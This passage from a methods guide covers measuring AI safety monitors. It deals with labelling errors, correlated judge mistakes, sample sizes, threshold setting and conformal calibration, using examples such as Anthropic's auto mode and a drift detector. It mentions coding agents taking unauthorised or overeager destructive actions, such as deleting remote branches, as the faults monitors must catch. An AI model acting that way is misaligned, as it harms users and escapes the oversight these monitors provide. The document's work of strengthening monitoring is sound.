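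The evaluator should decide in advance what each edit should do. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing language models as judges, requires users to specify where each type of edit applies, how the verdict should change, and how to validate the edit. This makes it harder to reinterpret a failed edit as a failure of the monitor, or the reverse.

The team should reserve some types of fault for testing the monitor. For example, they can use insecure code and false reports about tests to write the prompt and set the threshold, then test the finished monitor on unauthorised deletions. The training results on AutoMonitor-Bench show how much performance can differ between the types of fault used in development and new ones. It also helps to reserve an editing model and a source of responses for testing, since a new type of fault may still show the style of an editing model used in development.

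Injected errors may not be an adequate substitute for natural ones, even when the two match closely. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared injected mistakes in multiplication with mistakes that models made themselves. The injected mistakes covered nearly all of the models' own types of error, yet training on them did not teach the models to correct themselves. That experiment concerned training rather than testing, but it is a reason to keep natural incidents for a final check, however few there are. *OptArgus* uses separate sets of clean, injected and natural cases. Reporting separate detection rates for injected and natural faults prevents good results on many easy injected faults from hiding poor results on a few natural ones.

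## Labelling the responses and correcting for wrong labels

Someone has to label each response as acceptable or not, whether it comes from a log, a cue or an editing model. Some of these reference labels will be wrong. Because degraded responses are rare, a few wrong labels can multiply a monitor's measured false-positive rate. If the labeller and the monitor make the same mistakes, the labels can instead hide most of the false positives.

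### A labelling procedure

The evaluator first writes down the standard, with examples. Anthropic did something similar in May and June 2026, when it had a model grade actions in real coding sessions from 0 to 10 on how much harm they did and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for them. On the harm scale, overwriting a scratch file was a 0, deleting rows from a production database was a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code was a 10. With separate scales, a labeller is less likely to call an action unauthorised merely because it is destructive. Examples close to the line between acceptable and degraded are the most useful, since labellers rarely need help with obvious cases.

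Labellers should see everything relevant to the verdict, even if the monitor doesn't. For the agent that deleted remote branches, the evaluator might ask the user which branches they meant. If labellers see only the monitor's input, a missing fact can lead both to the same wrong verdict, and the test won't reveal the error. Extra context risks hindsight bias, because a reasonable action can look bad once the labeller knows it went wrong. So the standard should specify whether to judge an action by its outcome or by what the agent could have known.

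At least two people then label each response without seeing each other's answers or the monitor's verdict. They choose one of four answers:

- Acceptable.
- Degraded.
- Contested: the labeller has the relevant facts, but the standard allows either verdict.
- Cannot tell: the labeller lacks a fact or the expertise to decide.

When a labeller answers "cannot tell", the evaluator needs more information or a different labeller. A contested response goes into its own stratum. If labellers are forced to choose one label, the evaluator can't reconstruct these answers later. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this for comparisons between two responses. Response-set ratings also address this problem.

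Finally, a senior reviewer, again without knowing the monitor's output, gives the final label to every response that at least one labeller called degraded and to any other response on which the labellers disagreed. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the responses that every labeller called acceptable, because labellers can agree and still be wrong. The evaluator keeps the labellers' original answers so that readers can see how often the reviewer overruled them.

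### What agreement between labellers can show

Suppose two labellers each review the same 1,000 responses. Each calls 10 of them degraded, but only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 990 responses, or 99%, mainly because nearly everything is acceptable. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two labellers agreed on about 99% of responses, but two people who each call 99% of responses acceptable at random would agree 98.02% of the time, so kappa is only 0.49. The most informative figure is that when one labeller called a response degraded, the other agreed only half the time.

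The US Food and Drug Administration warns against relying on overall agreement in its guidance on evaluating diagnostic tests. It recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative results, and shows that even these figures depend on the base rate. In one of its examples, a new test is positive for 90.9% of the patients who tested positive on an older test. With four times as many healthy patients in the study, the figure drops to 76.8%, although neither test has changed. Labellers who agree well on a test set in which half the responses are degraded may therefore agree much less on the degraded responses in ordinary traffic.

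Agreement also doesn't establish that the labels are correct. In the same example, the two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients but are both wrong about 7 of those. Low agreement does show that some labels are unreliable, and an evaluator can sometimes use the amount of disagreement to correct the estimated rates. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* does this with kappa for medical tests in which experts interpret both the test and the reference. It found that, without the correction, both the detection rate and the share of healthy patients who test negative came out too low.

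### Testing the labellers

An evaluator can measure labellers' accuracy by hiding cases with known answers among the others. Anthropic's study of permission prompts used this method with 1,053 professional testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it measured, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded the tester's decision. Only 13.6% of testers refused the command.

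Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. It published the totals and the number of disagreements, from which the other two counts follow:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

All of these commands were dangerous, so none of auto mode's blocks was a false positive. But if the testers' approval were the reference label, 910 of the commands would count as acceptable. Auto mode blocked 800 of those 910, so its measured false-positive rate would be 88%.

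The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Labelling sessions should therefore be short, with cases with known labels spread throughout, because checking labellers only at the start would overstate their accuracy.

Dedicated labellers would probably do better than these figures suggest, because they only have to look for faults, whereas the testers were trying to complete a coding task and had no code of their own to lose. But the study is a strong argument against using approvals from a log as reference labels, because the people who gave those approvals were also trying to get something else done.

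### How wrong labels raise the measured rate

Two numbers describe the accuracy of the reference labels. The sensitivity, s, is the share of degraded responses that the labeller calls degraded. The specificity, c, is the share of acceptable responses that the labeller calls acceptable.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 responses are degraded, the labeller has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, and the monitor has a true false-positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90%. Suppose also that the labeller and the monitor make their mistakes independently. The evaluator calculates the false-positive rate from the responses that the labeller called acceptable:

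| | Labelled acceptable | Flagged among these |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable responses | 98,010 | 98 |
| Degraded responses | 300 | 270 |
| Total | 98,310 | 368 |

The measured rate is 368/98,310, or 0.37%, nearly four times the true rate. Most of the apparent false positives are degraded responses that the monitor caught and the labeller missed. With base rate b, true false-positive rate F and detection rate T, the general formula is:

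measured rate = [(1 − b)cF + b(1 − s)T] / [(1 − b)c + b(1 − s)]

When degraded responses are rare and the labeller seldom rejects acceptable ones, this is close to F + b(1 − s)T. The second term doesn't depend on F, so it matters most for the best monitors:

| True false-positive rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.26% |
| 1% | 1.27% |
| 0.1% | 0.37% |
| 0.01% | 0.28% |

With these labels, the measured false-positive rate cannot fall below 0.27% while the detection rate stays at 90%, even if the monitor never flags an acceptable response. The second term also grows with T, so catching more unacceptable responses can make a monitor's measured false-positive rate worse. If the detection rate were 50% instead of 90%, the measured false-positive rate would fall from 0.37% to 0.25%.

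The problem is worse when approvals are used as labels. If users caught only 13.6% of degraded actions and the monitor caught 89%, as in Anthropic's study, a true false-positive rate of 0.1% would appear as 0.88%.

The labeller's other kind of mistake, calling an acceptable response degraded, has little effect on the measured false-positive rate but can greatly lower the measured detection rate. In the example, the labeller makes this mistake on 990 responses and correctly identifies only 700 degraded ones. The monitor rightly passes nearly all of the 990, but each pass counts as a miss, so its measured detection rate is 37% instead of 90%.

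If three labellers each have a sensitivity of 70% and miss cases independently, a majority vote raises the sensitivity only to 78%. But 97% of degraded responses will get at least one "degraded" vote. Sending every response with at least one such vote to an adjudicator who is always right would reduce the measured rate from 0.37% to about 0.12%. If each labeller has a specificity of 99%, the adjudicator would have to review only about 3% of the acceptable responses. The gain is smaller if some faults are so subtle that all three labellers tend to miss them.

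### When the labeller and the monitor make the same mistakes

Now suppose a language model supplies the labels. A monitor wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 acceptable responses, so its true false-positive rate is 1%. The labelling model wrongly labels 60 of those 100 as degraded because of the same features that triggered the monitor. Those 60 then count as correct flags, which leaves 40 false positives among 9,940 responses labelled acceptable, a measured rate of 0.4%.

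The shared mistakes also inflate the measured detection rate. If the sample also contains 100 degraded responses, all correctly labelled, and the monitor catches 80, its true detection rate is 80%. Counting the 60 shared mistakes as detections raises the measured rate to 140/160, or 87.5%.

A single relation covers both examples:

measured false positives = (1 − r) × false flags + u × correct flags

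Here r is the share of the monitor's false flags that the labeller also calls degraded, and u is the share of the monitor's correct flags that the labeller calls acceptable. When the labeller's mistakes were independent of the monitor's, r was 1% and u was 30%, so the measured count of false flags was too high. When the two share mistakes, r is 60% and u is zero, so the count is too low. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* likewise notes that errors in a medical reference standard can make a test look better or worse, depending on whether the test and the reference tend to err in the same direction on the same patients.

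Language models do share many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Their main panel of ten judges consisted of five open-weight models, each with two kinds of prompt. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

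n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average error rate of the ten judges therefore varies about as much as that of 3.5 independent judges. This figure does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

More accurate judges did not make more independent errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found stronger correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. In the newer study, however, frontier models from different developers shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models did with one another. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a labelling model from another developer will make different mistakes from the monitor.

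Errors were much less correlated between frontier and open-weight models, at 0.07 on average. This is an advantage when open-weight models label a frontier monitor's flags, but they were only about 66% accurate with the same type of prompt. They would therefore make many independent mistakes and push the measured rate up instead of down.

A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a model built for making decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's high-confidence errors. The paper's evidence doesn't show whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or conventions that the human raters never wrote down. If the cause was unwritten conventions, some of these "errors" result from a gap in the standard, and the labels may need review. People and programs can also make the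 same mistakes. In Anthropic's study, testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those that it allowed.

Shared mistakes can also distort a comparison between monitors. Suppose two monitors each have a true false-positive rate of 1%, and the labelling model repeats 60% of the first monitor's mistakes but only 5% of the second's. The first monitor will appear to have a rate of 0.4% and the second 0.95%. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the difference between two tests only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference test's and the other's weren't. An evaluator who compares monitors built on different models should therefore be wary of using one of those models to label the responses.

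### Checking only the disagreements

A team that doubts its labels may ask an expert to review only the responses on which the labeller and the monitor disagree. The expert then never sees the responses that both got wrong, so those labels stay wrong.

The FDA calls the practice discrepant resolution and advises against it. Its example compares a new test with an imperfect older one on 220 patients. If an infallible expert examines the nine patients on whom the tests disagree, the results change as follows:

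| | Before the check | After the check | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5/176 = 2.8% | 0/174 = 0% | 1/169 = 0.6% |
| Detection rate | 40/44 = 90.9% | 45/46 = 97.8% | 44/51 = 86.3% |

The new test now looks better than it is on both measures, even though the expert made no mistakes. The measured detection rate is even further from the true rate than before. The seven patients whom both tests got wrong still count as successes because nobody examined them again.

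In the example of the labelling model, the expert would review 60 disagreements: the 40 false flags that the model had labelled acceptable and the 20 degraded responses that the monitor had missed. The expert would confirm the model's label every time, and the measured false-positive rate would stay at 0.4%.

To correct this error, the expert can also check some of the responses for which the monitor and the labelling model give matching labels. Both label 140 flagged responses as degraded. If the expert reviews a random half of these, they will find about 30 acceptable responses, which suggests about 60 in the full set. Adding these to the 40 known false positives gives 100, which raises the measured rate to the correct 1%.

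A milder form of the same bias arises when engineers investigate apparent false positives but never apparently correct flags. Each investigation can remove a false positive from the count but can't add one, so the measured rate can only go down.

Medical researchers still check only the results where a new test and the reference disagree. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports an investigation of 62 such results, 34 of which remained unresolved. After the investigation, the new test's agreement with the reference on positive samples rose to 95.3%. The paper does list the original result of each retested sample, so readers can see what changed.

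### Correcting many labels with a few

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on evaluating medical tests without a perfect reference for every patient. The suitable method depends on whether the evaluator has known error rates for an imperfect reference, a trustworthy verdict on some of the cases, or several imperfect references.

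Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the first situation in 1978. If π is the true share of degraded responses in a group, the labeller will call a share p of them degraded:

p = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives their estimator:

π = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The evaluator can correct a false-positive rate by applying this formula to the flagged responses. In the example with independent mistakes, the monitor flags 999 responses, and the labeller calls 631 of them degraded. With s = 70% and c = 99%, the formula gives π = 90.1%, so 900 flags are correct and 99 are false. Dividing 99 by the 99,000 acceptable responses recovers the true rate of 0.1%.

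The result depends heavily on s. If the evaluator believed that the labeller's sensitivity was 75%, the corrected rate would be 0.16%. At 65% it would be 0.03%.

The labelling model's estimated error rates must also hold for the flagged responses. In the example with shared mistakes, the model wrongly rejects 60 of 10,000 acceptable responses, so its overall specificity is 99.4%. But all 60 are among the 100 responses that the monitor wrongly flagged, so the model's specificity on those 100 is only 40%. Correcting with the overall specificity leaves the measured false-positive rate at about 0.4%, while correcting with the 40% gives the true rate of 1%. The experts who estimate the model's error rates therefore need to label many flagged responses.

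*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that judge answers. People label a small calibration set, and the evaluator uses it to estimate s and c. The paper gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates. It recommends starting with about ten examples of each true label, then collecting more of whichever label contributes more to the uncertainty.

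Adding machine labels can't make up for a small calibration set. For one imperfect judge, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points, even with unlimited machine labels. For the 999 flags above, a ten-point interval would cover about 100 flags, or 0.1 percentage points of the false-positive rate, which is as large as the rate itself.

The correction remains valid if the share of degraded responses changes between the calibration set and the test, as long as the labeller's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that these error rates may change from one model to another. The paper summarises a judge's quality as J = s + c − 1, the denominator of the correction, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its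 J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. The bias from reusing error rates across models grows as J shrinks, and in the biology test one corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A labeller's error rates may also change between one version of an agent and the next.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption. GPT-5.4 labelled 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, it correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it labelled 10% of a group similar, correcting for these errors would give a share of about 8%. But the calibration set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the team had to assume that the error rates were the same for those pairs, which the paper calls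 "a plausible but untested assumption".

Prediction-powered inference avoids assuming fixed error rates. An expert labels a random sample of the responses in question, and the labelling model labels all of them:

estimate = expert share in sample + λ × (model share overall − model share in sample)

Suppose an expert reviews 100 of the 999 flagged responses and finds 9 acceptable. The labelling model marks 34 of those 100 as acceptable, compared with 36.8% of all 999. The sample therefore contains slightly too few responses that the model marks as acceptable, so the estimate should be a little higher than 9%. The weight λ depends on how well the model's labels predict the expert's. Here it would be about 0.25, which gives an estimate of 9.7%, or about 97 false positives. If the model's labels did not help predict the expert's, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely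 on the expert's labels.

In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of this method performed better than Rogan and Gladen's correction when the judge was poor or its error rates differed between models. Lee and colleagues object that the method becomes biased if the calibration set doesn't resemble the test set. Both are right, because the two methods rely on different things staying constant. If an evaluator can draw the expert's sample at random from the monitor's flags, the calibration set will resemble the test set by design, so this method is usually the safer choice for measuring a false-positive rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a third approach, combining the two kinds of labels by maximum likelihood and setting limits on how bad the judge can be.

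### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

Sometimes no expert labels are available. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that it is still possible to estimate the error rates of two tests if both are applied to two populations. For a monitor and a labelling model, the probability that both call a response degraded in population i is:

T·s·bᵢ + F·(1 − c)·(1 − bᵢ)

The first term covers degraded responses that both recognise, and the second covers acceptable ones that both get wrong. Similar formulas cover the other three combinations of verdicts. The six unknowns are T, F, s, c and the base rate in each of the two populations. Each population supplies three independent counts, which gives just enough to solve for all six. One population is enough with three tests, as *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* explains.

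*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions: the base rate differs between the populations, each test has the same error rates in both, and the tests' errors are independent given the true condition.

The last two assumptions are doubtful for monitors. A monitor's false-positive rate often differs between kinds of traffic because of the spectrum effect. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since two language models may be misled by the same wording. Even medical tests that work differently can both miss mild cases, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out. With the 60 shared mistakes, Hui and Walter's method would again estimate a false-positive rate of about 0.4%, because it would attribute nearly all of the agreement to real faults. Checking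 the model's fit would do little to reveal the problem, since the model has as many unknowns as independent counts.

More complex models allow for some dependence between tests. But Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that models with different kinds of dependence can all fit the data well and still give different error rates. The FDA therefore recommends reporting results from a range of models. If their estimates of a monitor's false-positive rate range from 0.2% to 2%, having an expert review a hundred flags would be more useful than fitting another model.

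*BayesJudge* also works without trusted labels, but it estimates how each rater tends to err and how ambiguous each case is. It was designed for comparisons between two responses, so an evaluator would have to adapt it for most monitors. It shows each pair of responses to a language model in both orders, which lets it separate the model's bias towards a position from its preference between the responses.

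Zhang and colleagues tested the method on summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers, with GPT-4o-mini as an additional judge. They withheld one person's labels at a time and predicted them from everyone else's. Including GPT-4o-mini raised the accuracy of predicting experts' labels from 43.7% to 65.3%, but lowered it for crowdworkers' labels from 68.9% to 42.3%. GPT-4o-mini's judgments were closer to the experts', so including them moved the inferred verdicts away from the crowdworkers'. The method can estimate how the two groups differ, but the evaluator still has to choose which group's standard the monitor should meet.

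## How many examples are needed and how the threshold is chosen

Even with perfect labels, a small test set cannot establish a low false-positive rate. A monitor that flags none of 50 acceptable responses could still have a true rate of nearly 6%. If the evaluator also used those 50 responses to choose the threshold, the measured rate will probably be too low.

### What zero flags can show

If a monitor's true false-positive rate is f, it will flag none of n independent acceptable cases with probability (1 − f)^n. When it flags none, the 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

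| Acceptable cases, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Wang's detector of drift in coding sessions gives worse prompts lower scores and raises an alert when a score falls below −0.032. Wang chose that threshold using 50 aligned and 50 deviating prompts. The detector classified 84 of the 100 correctly, but Wang doesn't report how many of the 16 errors were false alarms and how many were misses. If 8 were false alarms, the false-positive rate would be 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 29%. Even with no false alarms on the 50 aligned prompts, the upper bound would have been about 6%.

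### How many cases a precise figure takes

How precisely an evaluator can estimate a low false-positive rate depends mainly on the number of false positives in the sample. If the evaluator expects X false positives, the actual count will usually be within 1.96·√X of X. To estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value, the evaluator needs 1.96/√X = 0.2, so X must be about 96. At a rate of 0.1%, the sample must contain about 96,000 acceptable cases to produce that many expected false positives.

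| True rate | Cases needed to be within a fifth | Cases needed to be within a half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 290 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.01% | 960,000 | 150,000 |

As long as degraded responses are rare, reviewers need to label only the flagged cases, perhaps a few hundred of the 96,000.

Showing that a rate is below some limit takes fewer cases. Zero flags in 3,000 cases would put the rate below 0.1%. But a monitor with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail 78% of such tests by flagging at least one case. With 20,000 cases, the evaluator could accept up to 12 flags, and the same monitor would pass 79% of the time.

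For published figures, the Wilson interval is a convenient choice:

(f + z²/2n ± z·√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

The simpler interval f ± 1.96·√(f(1 − f)/n) has zero width when there are no flags, which would imply that the rate is known exactly. Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls has a Wilson interval of about 0.29% to 0.54%. Its miss rate of 17% on 52 overeager actions, treated as nine misses in one run, has an interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's data therefore give a fairly precise false-positive rate, but the monitor could miss one overeager action in ten or more than one in four.

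Comparing two monitors is even harder. To distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.3% with 80% probability, an evaluator needs about 55,000 acceptable cases for each monitor if the two samples are separate. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can do such calculations and simulate comparisons in which two models tend to fail on the same items.

Testing both monitors on the same cases makes it much easier to tell whether their false-positive rates differ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each item instead of comparing two overall averages. Suppose that on the same 10,000 acceptable actions, the old monitor flags 40 and the new one flags 30, including 28 that the old one also flags. The difference is 0.1 percentage points. An analysis that ignores the pairing gives a margin of error of 0.16 points, so the difference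 could easily be chance. But the monitors disagree on only 14 actions, and the old one flagged 12 of those. A paired analysis reduces the margin of error to 0.07 points, so the difference is good evidence that the new monitor raises fewer false alarms on this kind of traffic.

### Actions from the same session

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but a monitor that misreads a request may wrongly flag several actions in the same session.

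The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·r

Here m is the number of actions per session, and r is the correlation between the monitor's errors on two actions in the same session. With 10,000 actions in sessions of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the sample carries about as much information as 1,700 independent actions. If Anthropic's 10,000 calls had this structure, the interval around 0.4% would widen to about 0.19%–0.83%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the calls came from.

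An evaluator can avoid guessing r by calculating a clustered standard error from the data:

SE = (1/n)·√Σ(F − k·f)²

The sum runs over sessions, with F the number of false flags in a session and k the number of acceptable actions in it. Suppose there are 40 false flags in 200 sessions of 50 acceptable actions each. If all 40 are in 8 sessions, 5 in each, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, more than twice the 0.06 that the formula for independent cases gives.

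Miller found differences of this size in real evaluations of language models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On another reading test it was only 10% larger, so the correction has to be estimated from the data. The method also needs enough clusters, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 because the clustered standard error tends to be too small with fewer. If errors cluster by user, a log with thousands of tool calls from a dozen users has only 12 clusters, which is too few.

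Sampling a few actions from each of many sessions is therefore better than sampling many actions from each of a few. With the same correlation, taking 5 actions from each of 2,000 sessions would reduce the design effect to 1.4. The 10,000 actions would give an estimate about as precise as 7,100 independent ones would.

### Weighing false flags against misses

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. With base rate b, false-positive rate f and detection rate d, the expected cost per response is:

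(1 − b)·f·(cost of a false flag) + b·(1 − d)·(cost of a miss)

Suppose again that a model gives 1,000,000 responses a week, of which 1,000 are degraded, and that each false flag takes five minutes to review. The loss from a miss is the damage a correct flag would have prevented. The last three columns give the weekly loss in hours.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | If a miss costs 2 hours | If a miss costs 8 hours | If a miss costs 100 hours |
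|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 98% | 4,200 | 4,320 | 6,160 |
| Medium | 1% | 90% | 1,030 | 1,630 | 10,830 |
| High | 0.1% | 70% | 680 | 2,480 | 30,080 |
| Very high | 0.01% | 40% | 1,210 | 4,810 | 60,010 |

The total time lost is lowest with the high threshold when each miss wastes 2 hours, with the medium threshold at 8 hours, and with the low threshold at 100 hours. Changing the base rate has a similar effect, because ten times as many degraded responses lead to ten times as many hours lost to misses at the same threshold.

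If the score is a trustworthy probability that the response is degraded, the rule for a single response is to flag it when that probability exceeds:

cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

If a false flag wastes five minutes and a miss wastes eight hours, the probability threshold for flagging is about 1%. The monitor should then flag many responses that are probably fine, because a miss wastes 96 times as much time as a false flag.

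Wang chose the drift detector's threshold by maximising Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. This method doesn't require an estimate of how harmful each kind of error is, but it implies one. The chosen threshold minimises the total harm from errors only if missing every degraded response would do as much harm as flagging every acceptable one. If 1 in 1,000 responses is degraded, a miss would have to be 999 times as harmful as a false flag.

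The consequences of a flag can also vary. In auto mode, for example, a third denial in a row is more disruptive than the first because it stops the agent. Some harms, such as a leaked customer database, may be impossible to price credibly. An operator who can't settle on a price may prefer to limit the false-positive rate and catch as many degraded responses as that limit allows. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach from hypothesis testing. The limit could be based, for instance, on how many flags the reviewers can handle.

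### Why the threshold needs its own data

Lowering a monitor's threshold until it flags 5% of the acceptable examples in a sample does not reliably keep its true false-positive rate below 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets for which they knew the true error rates. Only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

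The highest-scoring acceptable cases in the sample will sometimes score lower than is typical, which makes the threshold too low. Measuring the false-positive rate on the same cases won't show this error, because the threshold was chosen to make that rate about 5%, so a fresh test set is needed to detect it.

Each further choice made on the same data can add bias. At one stage, Wang's detector misclassified 23 of the 50 deviating prompts. Wang rephrased ten difficult examples, added them to the detector's descriptions of bad behaviour and retested it on the same 100 prompts, and the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.92. Wang acknowledges that the higher figure doesn't estimate performance on new prompts. The paper's figure of 0.83 for real sessions is also uncertain, because Wang writes in the section describing that test that the results are still to come. Neither figure measures how often the threshold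 of −0.032 would produce false alarms.

Real use also revealed a kind of false alarm that couldn't appear in tests on the aligned prompts. Wang estimates that about 80% of the false alerts in his own sessions came from automatic system notifications that the detector had treated as user prompts.

Detection rates are inflated in the same way. Anthropic tuned the first stage of auto mode's monitor to catch more of the 52 overeager actions, then measured its miss rate on the same 52, so the reported 6.6% is probably too low.

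An evaluator should use separate data to write the monitor's prompt, set the threshold and test the result. Each session, and preferably each user, should appear in only one of these sets. Otherwise, near-identical actions can appear in both the threshold-setting data and the test data.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed bound

Tong and colleagues offer a way to keep the true rate below a limit α with high probability. The evaluator sorts the scores of n acceptable cases that played no part in developing the monitor and uses the k-th lowest as the threshold. The probability that the true false-positive rate exceeds α is at most:

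Σ C(n, j)·(1 − α)^j·α^(n − j), for j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The evaluator picks the smallest k for which this sum is at most δ, the acceptable risk of failure. If even the highest score in the sample isn't a safe enough threshold, the sample is too small. The minimum size is:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 5% requires 59 acceptable cases, none of which the monitor flags. A 1% limit requires 299 and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995, close to the values given by the rule of three.

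With the minimum number of examples, the threshold has to be the highest score among the acceptable cases, which may let many degraded responses through. Larger samples allow a lower threshold. For a 1% limit on the false-positive rate, the method permits 4 flags among 1,000 acceptable cases (0.4%) and 83 among 10,000 (0.83%).

Conformal calibration offers a weaker guarantee and needs fewer cases. It compares a new response's score with the scores of n acceptable calibration cases:

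p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The monitor flags the response if p is at most α. If the new response is acceptable and comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any rank among their scores, so the probability of a false flag is at most α.

This probability is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration cases and a 1% limit, the true rate will exceed 1% for up to about 46% of sets, although usually not by much. Tong and colleagues' method would let the true rate exceed the limit for only 5% of sets. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the monitor for months has good reason to prefer their method.

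In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested conformal calibration on three language models that classified emails as legitimate or unwanted. They set a 1% limit and compared calibration on 2,000 separate legitimate emails with the usual method of choosing a threshold on a validation set.

| Model | False-positive rate, usual method | False-positive rate, conformal | Detection rate, usual method | Detection rate, conformal |
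|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The 4.0% rate for Claude is too far above the 1% limit to be explained by chance alone. A threshold with a true rate of 4% would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, and chance would almost never reduce that to the 17 that the limit allows. The handling of tied scores or a difference between the sets must have contributed, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of conformal calibration.

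Scores often tie because language models tend to give round numbers. Claude used only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, so few thresholds were available. No threshold for GPT-4o gave a false-positive rate between 0.1% and 1.5%. Averaging three runs with some randomness produced 105 different scores and a detection rate of 73% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. No calibration method can separate responses that receive the same score unless it breaks ties at random, and an operator may not want to tell a user that their command was flagged at random.

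Bista and colleagues found that calibration sets of 100 emails gave unstable results, and they recommend at least 1,000. They also use several limits at once, so that at most 10% of legitimate emails go to any kind of review, at most 1% to a specialist or an automatic block, and at most 0.5% to an automatic block.

For agents, the limit can apply to whole runs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, calibrates on the highest score in each successful run. This bounds the probability of any false alarm during a run, regardless of how many steps it has or how strongly their scores are correlated. The paper also uses Learn-then-Test, which checks candidate thresholds against limits on both false alarms and late or missed detections, and returns none if no threshold passes.

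*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) describes how to control both kinds of error by letting the classifier withhold a decision in some cases. A monitor could send those cases to a person. The error rates would then cover only the cases the monitor decided, so an evaluator should also report how many the monitor left undecided.

### When the guarantee lapses

These guarantees hold only if new acceptable responses resemble the calibration cases. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, its false-positive rate was 2.1%, above the 1% limit. Claude stayed within the limit when calibrated on either collection and tested on the other, but the method did not guarantee this.

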